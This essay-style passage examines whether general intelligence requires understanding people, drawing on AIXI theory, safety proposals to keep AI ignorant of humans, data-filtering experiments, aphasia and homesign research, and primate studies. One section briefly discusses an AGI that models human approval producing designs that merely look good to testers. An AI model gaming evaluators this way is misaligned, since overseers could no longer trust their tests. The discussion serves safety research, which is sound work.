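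### Legg and Hutter's measure

The argument's first premise has a mathematical version. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. At each step, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when someone tosses two coins, and gets a reward if it is right. With fair coins it should always guess one, but an intelligent agent would change its guess if the coins turned out to be biased.

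People can usually tell each other what the goal is, but Legg and Hutter chose not to rely on language to give their agents goals, because even dogs and cats, which are fairly intelligent, understand little of what we explain to them. They used rewards instead of the teaching language Turing had wanted, because an agent needs no language to receive rewards. Their framework therefore allows for intelligence without language.

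Their formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ,π)

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in view of everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation and reward in view of everything that has happened so far, including the agent's actions.
- V(μ,π) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. It lies between 0 and 1.
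- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment. It is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment on some fixed computer, called the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each additional bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ means that we add up the results for all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. There are infinitely many of them.
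- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's intelligence.

The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but that answer would be marked wrong in an intelligence test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for weighting them.

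Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would get a very low score because it could only play chess. A simple program that kept a table of which actions had brought rewards would do better. Legg and Hutter don't know how people would do, but they suggest that people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialized for handling information from human senses.

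No program can calculate K exactly for every environment, so the formula is a definition rather than a test. Legg and Veness (2011) point out in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that turning it into a practical test is not straightforward.

### AIXI and the reference machine

AIXI, an agent Hutter had defined some years earlier, has the highest possible score. It starts by assigning a probability to every computable environment, with higher probabilities for simpler ones. As observations come in, it lowers the probability of environments that fit them badly. At each turn, it calculates the possible results of every course of action and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

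AIXI has no special faculty for language or for other minds. If it operated among people and its rewards depended on them, it would learn about them the same way it learns about coins. This is probably the purest case for the entailment claim. However, nobody can build AIXI, because it depends on K, which is uncomputable. Even with K, working out all the possible futures would take far too much computation.

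Even this ideal agent can fail to learn about people. The complexity of an environment depends on the reference machine, because a program that is short on one computer may be long on another. When the task is only to predict a sequence, changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of errors. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that no such limit applies to AIXI.

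Leike and Hutter's proof works for any rule of behaviour that a computer can follow, including the rule of never speaking to anyone. They show how to construct a reference machine that gives very high weight to an environment that is just like the ordinary world until the agent speaks, after which the agent never gets any reward again. An AIXI that starts from this machine will stay silent for as long as it expects even a small reward from silence. It never finds out that speaking is safe in the ordinary world, because the two worlds look the same while it is silent. It would learn to predict the conversations around it, but not what it could gain by joining in.

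An AIXI built with one reference machine can therefore score close to the minimum when measured with another. Any agent that a computer can run, even one that does nothing, scores close to the maximum on some reference machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that these scores are entirely subjective.

The machines in these proofs are contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that they should count as unnatural. Legg and Hutter had expected the choice between simple reference machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. But nobody has found a principled way to say which machines are natural. Requiring that a machine can imitate a standard one with only a short additional program doesn't help much, since ten additional bits are enough for a machine that keeps AIXI silent until its expected reward falls below a thousandth of the maximum.

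If engineers made the agent explore more, it would eventually speak and discover that nothing terrible happened. But to guarantee this in every environment, it would also have to try actions it had good reason to think were disastrous. We can learn little from this result about which systems engineers are likely to build, but it does show that the entailment claim does not follow from a high score alone, even for an agent with unlimited computing power.

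### A toy calculation

Suppose there are only three environments, and an agent is perfect in the first two but useless in the third, which contains people. The complexities in this example are invented.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Agent's result | Contribution to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number puzzles | 3 bits | 128/1024 | 1 | 128/1024 |
| Simulated engines | 5 bits | 32/1024 | 1 | 32/1024 |
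| A town with people | 10 bits | 1/1024 | 0 | 0 |

The agent scores 160/1024 out of a possible 161/1024, about 99.4% of the maximum. It seems an agent could be almost perfectly intelligent and still have no idea how to deal with people.

The percentage is a misleading measure of how close an agent is to perfect intelligence, however. An agent that could do only number puzzles would get 128/161, or about 80%. Because simple environments dominate the sum, agents near the top that score within one percentage point of each other may have very different abilities.

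The result also depends on the invented complexities. On a reference machine that could describe the town in two bits and the other environments as before, the same agent would get only about 38%. People also appear in countless environments, and the weights of all these add up. Environments with people may not even be very complex in the relevant sense. A program that contained the laws of physics and a simple starting state might be fairly short and might produce people if it ran long enough, even though a full description of one person's habits would be enormous. The program would still need more bits to specify where in that universe the agent was.

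Another problem is that the toy agent's abilities are assumed to be independent. A real agent that did well in nearly all environments up to some moderate complexity could hardly have a separate trick for each, because the number of possible programs doubles with each additional bit. It would need a general way of learning, which might well work on people too. The calculation shows that an agent can score high while being ignorant of people, but not how often this would happen.

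### From ideal agents to real ones

A real system can't consider every possible environment. Its engineers have to choose a type of network, a training method and a budget, and each choice makes some patterns easier to find than others. A design that is excellent for simulating heat and metal may be poor at following a conversation. Legg and Hutter leave limits on computation out of their definition. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we would not call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. That seems right about the word "intelligence", but it means we can infer little from an ideal agent's success about what an agent with limited computation will learn.

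A system may also have no incentive to learn about people. Legg and Hutter describe a very complex environment in which the agent gets the maximum reward whatever it does, so it has no reason to learn about its surroundings. More generally, an agent loses no reward by having a bad model of the parts of its environment that don't affect its reward. If engineers reward the engine-designing machine only for fuel efficiency in a simulator, learning about drivers will not raise its score. That changes if people decide which designs to accept, because the machine can then get more reward by learning what they like.

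Lastly, a system may be able to learn a skill it lacks. Legg and Hutter compare a child, who learns quickly but makes mistakes an adult would avoid, with an adult. Which of them seems more intelligent depends on how long we give them. They think that handling a hard problem immediately shows experience, whereas intelligence is the ability to learn as quickly as the problem allows. By this standard, a machine that has never encountered a person could be far more intelligent than any diplomat and still negotiate very badly at first.

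How long a machine stays terrible at dealing with people depends on how it learns. It can play millions of games of chess against itself, but people answer slowly, and someone it offends may refuse to talk to it again. Learning from recordings and text would let it avoid most of this trial and error. Access to human records therefore probably matters more than access to people for the claim that general competence entails competence with people.

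### Proposals to keep machines ignorant of people

Some AI safety researchers would like to build AI that is intelligent but knows little about people. Ramana Kumar, then at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the case for this in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They describe an AGI that designs a transit system for a new city. Its makers test it on invented cities, and the designs look good. If the AGI knows nothing about people, the designs probably look good because they are good. But if it can predict what people approve of, the test is weaker evidence, because the AGI may have found designs that merely look good, which are easier to produce.

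Kumar and Garrabrant also argue that software errors are more dangerous in a machine that understands human preferences. OpenAI had such an error in 2019, when a bug reversed the sign of the reward while researchers were training a language model on human ratings. The raters had given very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write only that, in fluent English. The same bug in a machine that didn't understand human preferences would more likely have produced something useless.

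Some researchers suggest that a system trained in computer-generated virtual worlds would be much less likely to form a model of humans than one trained on human text and video. Under Evan Hubinger's similar "STEM AI" proposal (2020), developers would train a system only on problems in mathematics, science and engineering, and inspect its internal workings to check that it was not reasoning about anything else.

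The researcher davidad proposed a stricter test for the training data. Every input should be just as likely in ours as in a universe where octopus-like creatures made of organosilicon had built the AI and atoms obeyed the Bohr model, an early theory that physicists have since abandoned. Such an input gives no evidence about which universe the machine is in. The test relies on the limit that Yudkowsky accepts, so no amount of intelligence could get around it. Even AIXI could learn from such inputs only what people and the octopus-like creatures have in common, such as an interest in certain mathematical problems.

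But a machine trained on such data couldn't design an engine for us either, because measurements of real metals would fail the test. Developers could relax the test to allow facts about physics and exclude only facts about people, but the machine still couldn't do many useful tasks. To design a faster computer chip, a system needs to know how existing factories work, which tools and materials are on sale, and what customers mean by a working chip. To get the chip made, it would also have to deal with suppliers and officials. Only a few narrow parts of the job, such as finding the most compact layout for a given circuit, require no knowledge of people.

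Critics of the idea object more generally that a powerful system could do a vast number of things, and people want very few of them. Each bit of information about what people want halves the range of possibilities, so a system that does a complicated job well must have received many such bits, which amount to knowledge of people. Kumar and Garrabrant accept much of this. They admit that nobody knows how to turn a vague request into an exact specification automatically without modelling humans, and that systems with human models may perform better. A company that avoided such models might then fall behind its competitors.

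This objection is about usefulness, however, and a machine can be intelligent without being easy to use. For some tasks, people could write the exact specifications themselves, as mathematicians do when they state a theorem for a computer to prove. The objection gives companies a strong reason to teach their systems about people, but it doesn't show that a system without such knowledge would be less intelligent.

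Almost any data also contains traces of humans. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even abstract puzzles contain information about their designers. A library of theorems reflects what mathematicians found interesting, and decimal measurements suggest creatures with ten fingers. These traces are a problem for anyone who needs a machine to know nothing about us. They give little support to the priority claim, which requires mastery of language and social cognition, because a machine could guess that its makers had ten fingers without being able to tell a promise from a threat.

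### Experiments on filtering training data

Developers who want an ignorant machine need to know whether it will stay ignorant. Recent experiments have tested this on narrower topics by removing them from language models' training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) from scratch. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, between 8% and 9% of all documents.

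Someone who always picked the longest answer on the standard multiple-choice test would score 46%, so O'Brien and colleagues left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never saw the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, and their general abilities outside biology did not noticeably suffer.

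O'Brien and colleagues also trained the filtered models further on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text on the missing topic. The models were far more resistant to relearning it than models that had learned the topic and then been trained to suppress it. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text brought none of the knowledge back. But the filtered models answered well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer.

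In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content from training data by deleting individual tokens instead of whole documents. They trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. It scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Filtering made it slightly worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine, but not at other subjects.

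Over the range of model sizes tested, the filter had a larger effect on larger models. If general ability could make up for missing data, we would expect the gap to shrink as models grew, because larger models would work out more of the missing medicine for themselves. These models are tiny by current standards, so a much more capable system might behave differently. But the result fits the view that competence in other areas does not supply facts that the data leave out.

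Other results favour the weaker reading of the entailment claim, which requires only that a system be able to learn. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could use biological information as soon as they were given it. Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models were further behind unfiltered ones in medical knowledge, but needed less additional medical text, as a proportion of their original training, to catch up.

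Rathi and Radford could still tell from a filtered model's internal activity whether it was processing a medical word, almost as reliably as with an unfiltered model. They suspect that the model merely separates familiar words from unfamiliar ones, since its activity was much less useful for telling neurology from infectious disease. Small amounts of text that get past a filter can also matter. They note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, learned some basic French although its training documents were in English, apparently from French phrases quoted in them.

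All of these models learned from human language, including a great deal of text about people, so the experiments do not test the independence claim. They may also be a poor guide to what would happen if someone tried to filter people out of the training text. A program can learn to recognize medical text by its vocabulary, but no particular vocabulary marks off information about people. Almost every sentence anyone has written reflects what its author knew, wanted or expected a reader to understand, so a filter that removed all such information would leave very little text.

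Removing that much text would also make the model less capable. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that a language model trained with enough computation does best on unfiltered data, even when much of it is low quality. The experiments filtered text by quality, not by topic, but they suggest that even poor text has some value for training. An engineer who wanted a capable machine that knew little about people would probably do better to start from other material, such as physical simulations, formal proofs and games.

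## Studies of people who think without language

Whether physical simulations, proofs and games would be enough to produce a general intelligence depends partly on what language contributes to thinking. Raising a child without language to find out would be unethical, so researchers study adults who have lost most of their language to strokes or infections, and deaf people who grew up without learning one. Some adults who lose language still reason very well, whereas people who never had one struggle with certain tasks.

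### Aphasia and the language network

Aphasia is a loss of language caused by brain damage. It ranges from trouble finding words to global aphasia, in which a person can hardly speak, write or understand language. According to Michalowski's *Separating logic and language*, specialists have long known that people with aphasia may still play chess, solve sudoku puzzles or manage the family's money.

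The neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko believed as a student that complex thought depends on language. In an interview for Scientific American's *You Don't Need Words to Think*, she recalls looking for a brain region that handles nested structure both in sentences and in other kinds of thought. She never found one, but she and others did find a language network, a set of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left. Researchers locate it in each person with functional MRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain. The person reads sentences and then strings of made-up words, and the areas that respond more strongly to the sentences make up the network.

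These areas are active whether someone listens, reads, watches signing, speaks or writes. They respond to both the meanings of words and how words combine. If people think in the words and grammar of their language, the network should be active while they think, and people who lose it should lose the ability to think. In *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) argue that both predictions have failed for every kind of thought tested so far.

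Some people with severe aphasia can do mathematics, plan, find their way around, work out causes and understand what another person believes. In healthy adults, the language network is barely active during mathematics, logic problems and thinking about other people's minds, while other networks respond. The multiple demand network, in the frontal and parietal lobes on both sides of the brain, is active during many difficult tasks, and a separate network is active when people think about what others believe or want.

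Fluent language does not guarantee good reasoning either. Many people with Down syndrome or Williams syndrome have an intellectual disability but a near-typical command of words and grammar. Fedorenko and colleagues add that some features of language suit communication better than thought. For example, most words have several meanings, which saves effort when a listener can guess the right one from context. This would be strange in a medium for thinking, because our thoughts don't seem ambiguous to us.

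### Two patients and a test of logic

Logic was the biggest gap in this evidence, and it is also where language seems most likely to play a role. Like a sentence, a logical statement has parts that combine according to rules, and it can itself be part of a larger statement. *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought is not natural language* (Kean, Fung and colleagues, 2026) tested two men with severe aphasia and scanned 29 healthy adults.

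G.S., aged 50, had worked in cybersecurity before a stroke. S.A., aged 78, was a former police sergeant who had left school at 15 and lost much of his language to a brain infection 33 years earlier. Neither could reliably understand a sentence such as "The diver splashed the dolphin", in which only the grammar shows who did what.

In the rule-finding task, the men saw a list of numbers and a second list that a hidden rule had produced from it. For example, the list 5, 7 became 7, 5, 7. They then wrote down what the rule would do to a new list, learned whether they were right, and tried again. The rule might reverse a list, delete repeated numbers or move the first three numbers to the end. The researchers counted a rule as solved when someone consistently answered correctly. Forty healthy people of similar age did the same task. In the pattern task, the men chose which of five pictures completed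 an array of shapes.

The language scores below come from an earlier summary of the study, *The Language of Thought is not Language* by Kean, Fung and colleagues. Guessing would get about half the answers right in the sentence tests.

| Test | G.S. | S.A. |
|---|---|---|
| Written sentences, active ("The diver splashed the dolphin") | 32/40 | 34/40 |
| Written sentences, passive ("The dolphin was splashed by the diver") | 6/40 | 12/40 |
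| Spoken sentences, active and passive | 22/80 | 30/80 |
| Matching written words to pictures | 63/66 | 53/66 |
| Naming pictures of things with common names | 19/20 | 1/20 |
| Finding number rules | 39/40 | 19/25 |
| Completing patterns | 26/30 | 25/30 |

Neither man differed significantly from the healthy group at finding rules. Both scored in roughly the top 4% for their age at completing patterns, with G.S. 1.8 standard deviations above average and S.A. 2.3. They could also use gestures, numbers or sketches to explain rules they had found.

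The comparison was slightly uneven because the patients worked through about four to six rules per session, while the healthy people did ten in one sitting. No one tested the men on these tasks before their injuries, so the damage may have weakened their reasoning somewhat. But they still reasoned better than most people their age on the pattern test.

The table also shows how much language the men had kept. Both could match most written words to pictures, and G.S. could name nearly all the common things. Their scores on written sentences suggest that they often took the first person or animal mentioned to be the one who acted. So the results are strong evidence that people can reason without the grammar of their language, but weaker evidence that they can reason without its words.

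### Brain scans during reasoning

Kean and colleagues also scanned healthy adults during two kinds of reasoning. They used the number lists to study inductive reasoning, which means finding a general rule from examples. They compared brain activity in 17 people while they searched for a rule and after they had been shown the rule and only had to apply it. The language network was slightly more active during the search. This difference was statistically significant, but less than a quarter as large as the difference between reading sentences and reading made-up words. Even during the search, the network was no more active than when people read made-up words.

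In a study of deductive reasoning, which means working out what follows from given statements, 23 people judged easy and hard arguments about a block. An easy argument might say that a large block cannot be yellow and this block is large, so it is not yellow. A hard one might use the same rule but say that the block is yellow, so it is not large. People found the second kind more difficult, but their language network was no more active than during the first. The network was active throughout because they had to read the problems, but about as active as when they read ordinary sentences.

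Searching for number rules and solving hard pattern puzzles activated the multiple demand network, but harder deductions instead activated other frontal and parietal areas.

Comparing hard problems with easy ones can miss any process that both require equally. If the language network did part of the reasoning while working out how "if" and "not" fit together, it might be just as active for easy problems as for hard ones. Kean and colleagues also accept that functional MRI could miss brief use of the network. The patients' results partly reduce these concerns, but the men could not do the verbal arguments, and the pattern puzzles they did instead mix deduction with induction. The case against language as the medium of reasoning is therefore strongest for induction.

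### Aphasia studies that found poorer reasoning

Larger studies of aphasia have had less encouraging results. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015) compared 37 people who had aphasia after a left-hemisphere stroke with 23 whose language was normal after such a stroke. One task was to arrange pictures into a story. People with aphasia got 35% of the possible points, and the others got 61%.

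Baldo and colleagues also gave 81 stroke patients a card-sorting test. Patients had to work out from feedback whether to sort by colour, shape or number, and notice when the examiner changed the rule without warning. On average, patients with aphasia completed 2.6 of the six rounds, and those without it completed 4.4. Patients with poorer speech comprehension also tended to do worse on the test. Baldo and colleagues suspect that people solve such problems partly by talking to themselves, and that aphasia disrupts this inner speech. They cite Jill Bolte Taylor, a neuroanatomist who had a stroke and later described a silence inside her head. She could still think in pictures, but not in the same way as before.

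Kean and colleagues offer a different explanation, that a stroke often damages both the language areas and nearby areas that support other kinds of thinking. In the story-arranging study, the damaged region was on average more than four times as large in the people with aphasia. Baldo and colleagues corrected for the size of the damage, but this cannot fully correct for its location. One person who reasons well after losing language shows that a person can reason without it, however many others have lost both abilities.

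Baldo and colleagues argue that aphasia affects reasoning in particular, because the two groups did not differ significantly at spotting what was missing from a picture. But the averages on that task were 49% and 69%, a gap not much smaller than in the story task. More people with aphasia also scored in the impaired range at spotting missing parts (19%) than at arranging stories (14%). The story task may itself involve language. *Neural basis of linguistic factors involved in thought* argues that people probably use language internally to understand and construct a story, even when the test contains only pictures.

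Language probably still helps with some reasoning. Healthy people do worse on some problems when they have to repeat nonsense syllables aloud, while tapping a rhythm interferes much less. Kean and colleagues argue that many such experiments lack a comparison task of equal difficulty, and that repeating syllables mainly occupies brain areas for speech rather than those for meaning and grammar. Neither the stroke studies nor these experiments show that an adult needs language to reason, though it may make some problems easier. A machine might get the same help from any other way of keeping track of intermediate results.

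### Deaf adults without a shared language

Everyone in the aphasia studies had learned language in the normal way. Deaf people who did not are better evidence about whether someone needs language to develop an ability. Between 90% and 95% of deaf children have hearing parents who do not know a sign language. In Nicaragua, some of these children cannot learn one because they live too far from special schools and other deaf people, or are too poor. They invent systems of gestures, called homesign, to communicate with their families, and some reach adulthood with only homesign. Homesign has some grammatical structure, but the homesigner's relatives never fully share it.

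*Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* (Gagne and Coppola, 2017) compared four homesigners aged 26 to 35 with six deaf adults who had helped create Nicaraguan Sign Language as children at a school in Managua, and with eight hearing Spanish speakers who had little or no schooling.

The homesigners could tell which picture an experimenter saw on the other side of a card. They also did as well as the other groups at choosing a photograph that showed how a toy truck looked from the experimenter's seat. In another test, the experimenter took an instant photograph of a toy duck on a chair, laid the photograph face down before the image appeared, and replaced the duck with a truck. All the homesigners knew that the photograph would show the duck, so they understood that a picture can be out of date.

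The false-belief test used the participants' own experience instead of a story. Participants saw plates with one, two and four cookies and picked the best plate. Everyone picked the plate with four, then discovered that those cookies were fake. When the experimenter asked again, everyone picked the plate with two. Participants then had to predict which plate another person would choose, with a reward for a correct answer. To predict that a newcomer would pick the fake cookies, they had to set aside what they had just learned.

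The homesigners did worse than both comparison groups on this and a similar test, even though the tests required hardly any language. *False belief understanding requires language experience, but its precursor abilities do not* (Gagne, Goico and colleagues, 2018) describes the homesigners' understanding of false belief as limited. Lack of schooling probably doesn't fully explain this, since the Spanish speakers had hardly any schooling either. Perhaps people need conversation to learn how often others are mistaken. They can see which plate someone chooses, but in conversation she can also tell them that she thought the cookies were real.

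However, four people are a very small sample, and some people in the comparison groups also failed. An adult who has spoken Spanish all her life surely knows that people can be wrong, so failing this test does not prove that someone lacks the idea. Begby (2023), in *Theory of mind deficits in language delayed deaf subjects?*, also questions what false-belief tasks show about deaf people who learned language late. In everyday life, the homesigners showed no sign of social impairment and dealt readily with friends and strangers.

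A comparison between generations of signers also suggests that language matters. Gagne and Coppola report that Pyers and Senghas studied the first children at the Managua school and a later group who learned the new language from them. As adults, the first group used fewer verbs for mental states, such as thinking and wanting, and passed false-belief tests less often. Both groups joined the signing community before age six, but the later group learned a more developed language.

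Some training experiments with hearing children support the same conclusion. Children who practise sentences such as "She thinks that the toy is in the box" sometimes become able to pass false-belief tests. These sentences may help because they can be true even when the thought they report is false.

### Numbers and abstract patterns

Language also seems to matter for learning about numbers. Lupyan and colleagues mention a 2011 study by Spaepen and others in which adults without number words struggled with exact quantities. Some people with severe aphasia, however, can still do mathematics. It seems that people who have learned exact numbers can keep them after losing most of their language, but that people who never learn number words may not discover exact numbers on their own.

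Baldo and colleagues describe a similar contrast in abstract reasoning. A woman they call Chelsea was born deaf in a rural area and did not encounter language until she was 32. Her family communicated with her by pointing, gesturing and miming. She did household chores and looked after younger siblings. After she got hearing aids and lessons, she learned many words but very little grammar.

Chelsea scored average or better on jigsaw puzzles and on copying patterns with coloured blocks. On a test of abstract patterns much like the one that S.A. and G.S. took, she solved every item that only required completing a visual pattern, but just 20% of those that required working out relations between the shapes. Her parents and two sisters scored in the normal range on a harder version.

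All three people had poor grammar, but the two men were far better at these patterns than most people their age. Unlike Chelsea, they had grown up with language, but they had also gone to school, which she had not. Baldo and colleagues argue that a lack of schooling would have lowered all her scores. But schools teach children to work with abstract symbols and diagrams, so missing school might well lower scores on such patterns more than on jigsaws. Her parents had left school after sixth and ninth grade and still scored normally, which makes schooling a less likely explanation without ruling it out.

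Fedorenko and colleagues interpret such cases differently. They point out that people who grow up without language can still learn mathematics, reason about relations and understand chains of causes, although some abilities develop late. A child without language also misses most of what other people could have told her about the world, so her difficulties might come from missing information rather than from a lack of words to think with.

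### Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten's reply

Lupyan and colleagues accept that adults process grammar in specialized brain areas, but deny that this makes the rest of their thinking independent of language. They argue that as people become skilled at a language, the processing of sounds and grammar becomes specialized and separates from other processing. Because the separation results from learning, it cannot show that the other abilities developed without language. This would also explain why aphasia often spares theory of mind, even though people who grow up without language have difficulty understanding that others can hold false beliefs.

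They compare the brain to a language model, in which the parts that make verbs agree with their subjects may be quite distinct from the parts that diagnose an illness. That separation would not show that the model could have learned medicine without text.

Fedorenko and colleagues answer that young children, including four-year-olds, already have a language network separate from their systems for reasoning. This is evidence against the idea that children first reason with their language areas. But a four-year-old has already heard language for years, and researchers know little about what these areas do between six months and three years, because children that young are hard to scan. Evidence on when children begin to reason logically is mixed. Some experiments suggest that infants who cannot yet speak understand that an object missing from one of two places must be in the other, but in other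 experiments children of two and a half fail at such inferences.

Kean and colleagues reply that learning an idea through language does not mean thinking about it in language, just as learning from pictures does not mean thinking with the visual system. That seems right, but it is compatible with what Lupyan and colleagues claim. Someone might learn the idea of exact number from words and then use it without them. Kean and colleagues say that their results do not show whether children need language to learn to reason. The adult evidence therefore refutes the claim that people think in language, but barely affects the claim that they acquired certain ideas through it.

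### Language as a store of abstractions

According to Lupyan and colleagues, language contributes by compressing information. A word such as "nine" replaces a detailed impression of nine particular things with a short label that fits any nine things, whatever their colour, size or position. "Same" is even more abstract, because two things can be the same in colour, shape or almost anything else. Children and other primates who have learned a word or symbol for sameness can succeed at some tasks that require comparing relations. In experiments where everyone has the same experience of the objects, people also learn a category more easily if it has a name.

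A speaker inherits thousands of these labels from earlier generations. Lupyan and colleagues think this explains why predicting text teaches a neural network so much. People write about recipes, feelings and scientific findings, and a network that predicts all this well has to learn many of the distinctions that people found useful. On this account, language models were the first systems with such wide abilities because their training data contained ideas that other systems would have had to discover.

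Studies of people give uneven support to their prediction that systems trained without language would struggle with theory of mind, analogy and a wide range of skills. On theory of mind, the studies of Nicaraguan adults are small but consistent. On analogy, the evidence comes from Chelsea's scores and the experiments with words for relations, but neither directly shows what an uneducated but otherwise typical person without language would fail to learn. There is little direct evidence on the wide range of skills, because nobody has compared how many unrelated skills people with and without language can learn.

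It is also unclear whether the abstractions have to come from language. Kean and colleagues agree that language compresses information very effectively, but note that digits and diagrams do too. Nobody has shown that language is better. A collection of formal proofs or computer programs also contains ideas that took people generations to develop. A machine that learned from one might inherit many human abstractions without learning any ordinary language. If it became generally intelligent, the claim that language must come first would be false, but Lupyan and colleagues could fairly say that the machine still depended on the work of many human minds.

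### What the human evidence can show about machines

Studies of aphasia show that a person can reason well with very little working grammar, so engineers have no reason to assume that every thinking machine must reason in sentences. But S.A. was 45 when he lost most of his language, and he may have needed it to develop his reasoning. The closest machine equivalent would be a fully trained language model with damaged grammar, and its remaining abilities would not show whether it could have acquired them without text.

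Homesigners and Chelsea are closer to the machine that the independence claim describes, since they developed most of their abilities without a conventional language. They count against a very strict version of the priority claim. Someone who can run a household, look after children and solve unfamiliar visual puzzles has a good deal of general intelligence, even if she would lose marks on a test for well-educated adults. But Chelsea had gestures, homesigners had gesture systems with some of the structure of a language, and all of them had human brains, which evolution may have given abilities that a new machine would have to learn.

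The people in these studies also grew up among others, who fed them, showed them how to do things and responded to their gestures. So we cannot learn from these studies whether general intelligence requires an understanding of people. A machine that learned only from simulated engines would have neither language nor contact with people, and no human case comes close to that.

The difficulties of people without language also don't show how far such a machine would get. A person has only one lifetime to reinvent what others learned from words, and few people could invent a number system in that time. A machine could practise for the equivalent of many lifetimes and pass its results on to copies of itself. This might make up for the missing vocabulary, or it might be far too expensive.

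Experiments with machines can separate some factors that always occur together in people. Fedorenko told Scientific American that researchers cannot restrict the language a child hears, but can train a neural network on only certain kinds of input. Researchers could, for instance, give two networks the same information, in words for one and in another form for the other. If only the network trained on words learned to reason by analogy, that would mean words contribute something beyond the facts they convey.

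## Studies of social life and intelligence in animals

All humans grow up around other people, but many animals live mostly alone, so biologists can compare species to see whether a demanding social life goes with greater intelligence. According to the social intelligence hypothesis, an animal's hardest problems come from others of its own kind, so life in groups should favour individuals with more general intelligence.

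### Humphrey's argument

The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey was puzzled that apes solve reasoning problems in the laboratory that seem to have no counterpart in the wild. *The social function of intellect* (Humphrey, 1976) describes two months he spent watching gorillas, which had plenty of food and few predators and did little but eat, sleep and play. Chimpanzees use tools to fish for termites, but they learn this by trial and error or by copying each other, which takes little reasoning. Natural selection should not maintain an ability that uses a lot of resources if animals rarely need it, so Humphrey looked for something else that required reasoning.

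Humphrey argues that a species that depends on learned techniques benefits from long childhoods and from groups in which the young can learn from their elders. But the members of such a group also compete for food and mates. Each has to work out how the others will respond to what it does, while they do the same, which Humphrey compares to chess. If the animals that are better at this have more offspring, the next generation faces cleverer opponents and needs to be cleverer still. He calls this a ratchet, and expects it to stop when social manoeuvring takes too much time away from finding food.

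Humphrey acknowledged that wolves seemed less intelligent than his theory predicted for animals with complex societies, and that orangutans seemed too intelligent for their simple social lives. He also admitted that researchers had no agreed way to measure either social complexity or intelligence.

### Brain size, group size and diet

In work published in 1992 and 1993, the anthropologist Robin Dunbar compared 36 genera of primates by their neocortex ratio, the volume of the brain's outer layer divided by the volume of the rest. The ratio accounted for about three quarters of the variation in group size. In *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, the anthropologist Alex DeCasien recalls that Dunbar's graphs convinced her as a student. One showed larger groups in species with a higher ratio, and another showed no relationship between the ratio and how much fruit a species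 ate.

DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017), in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, used newer primate family trees and statistical methods. They studied more than 140 species, over three times as many as previous studies, according to the World Economic Forum's *Forget social lives, our brain size could all be down to diet* (2017). After they corrected for body size and how closely the species were related, diet predicted brain size, but group size, social system and mating system did not. Fruit-eaters had roughly 25% more brain tissue than leaf-eaters of the same body weight.

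The correction for relatedness matters because species often share traits that they inherited from a common ancestor. If one ancestor had a large brain and lived in large groups, twenty descendant species with both traits are closer to one piece of evidence than to twenty.

Eating fruit might favour larger brains because fruit is scattered and seasonal, so an animal has to remember where and when to find it. Fruit also supplies more energy than leaves, and brains use a lot of energy. This would help explain why the orangutan, which spends much of its time alone and eats mainly fruit, has a large brain.

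Dunbar measured one part of the brain and DeCasien and colleagues measured all of it, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other. Neither measured intelligence, and a correlation with diet cannot show whether better food allowed larger brains or larger brains helped animals find better food. But the larger study removes much of the support that brain size once seemed to give the social hypothesis. In a summary for TheScienceBreaker, DeCasien's team suggests that in human evolution, the intelligence needed to hunt and cook may have come first and provided the basis for complex social skills. That would reverse the order that the priority claim requires.

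### Young children compared with apes

A more direct approach is to give different species the same tests. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Each did sixteen tasks, which took three to five hours in total. The physical tasks involved finding hidden rewards, comparing quantities and understanding causes. The social tasks involved learning from a demonstration, communicating, following someone's gaze and recognizing what someone was trying to do.

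The children were far ahead of the apes only on the social tasks. If people simply had more general intelligence than apes, the children should have been ahead by a similar amount on both kinds of task.

| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causes | 65% | 66% | 55% |
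| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Gaze and intentions | 65% | 40% | 36% |

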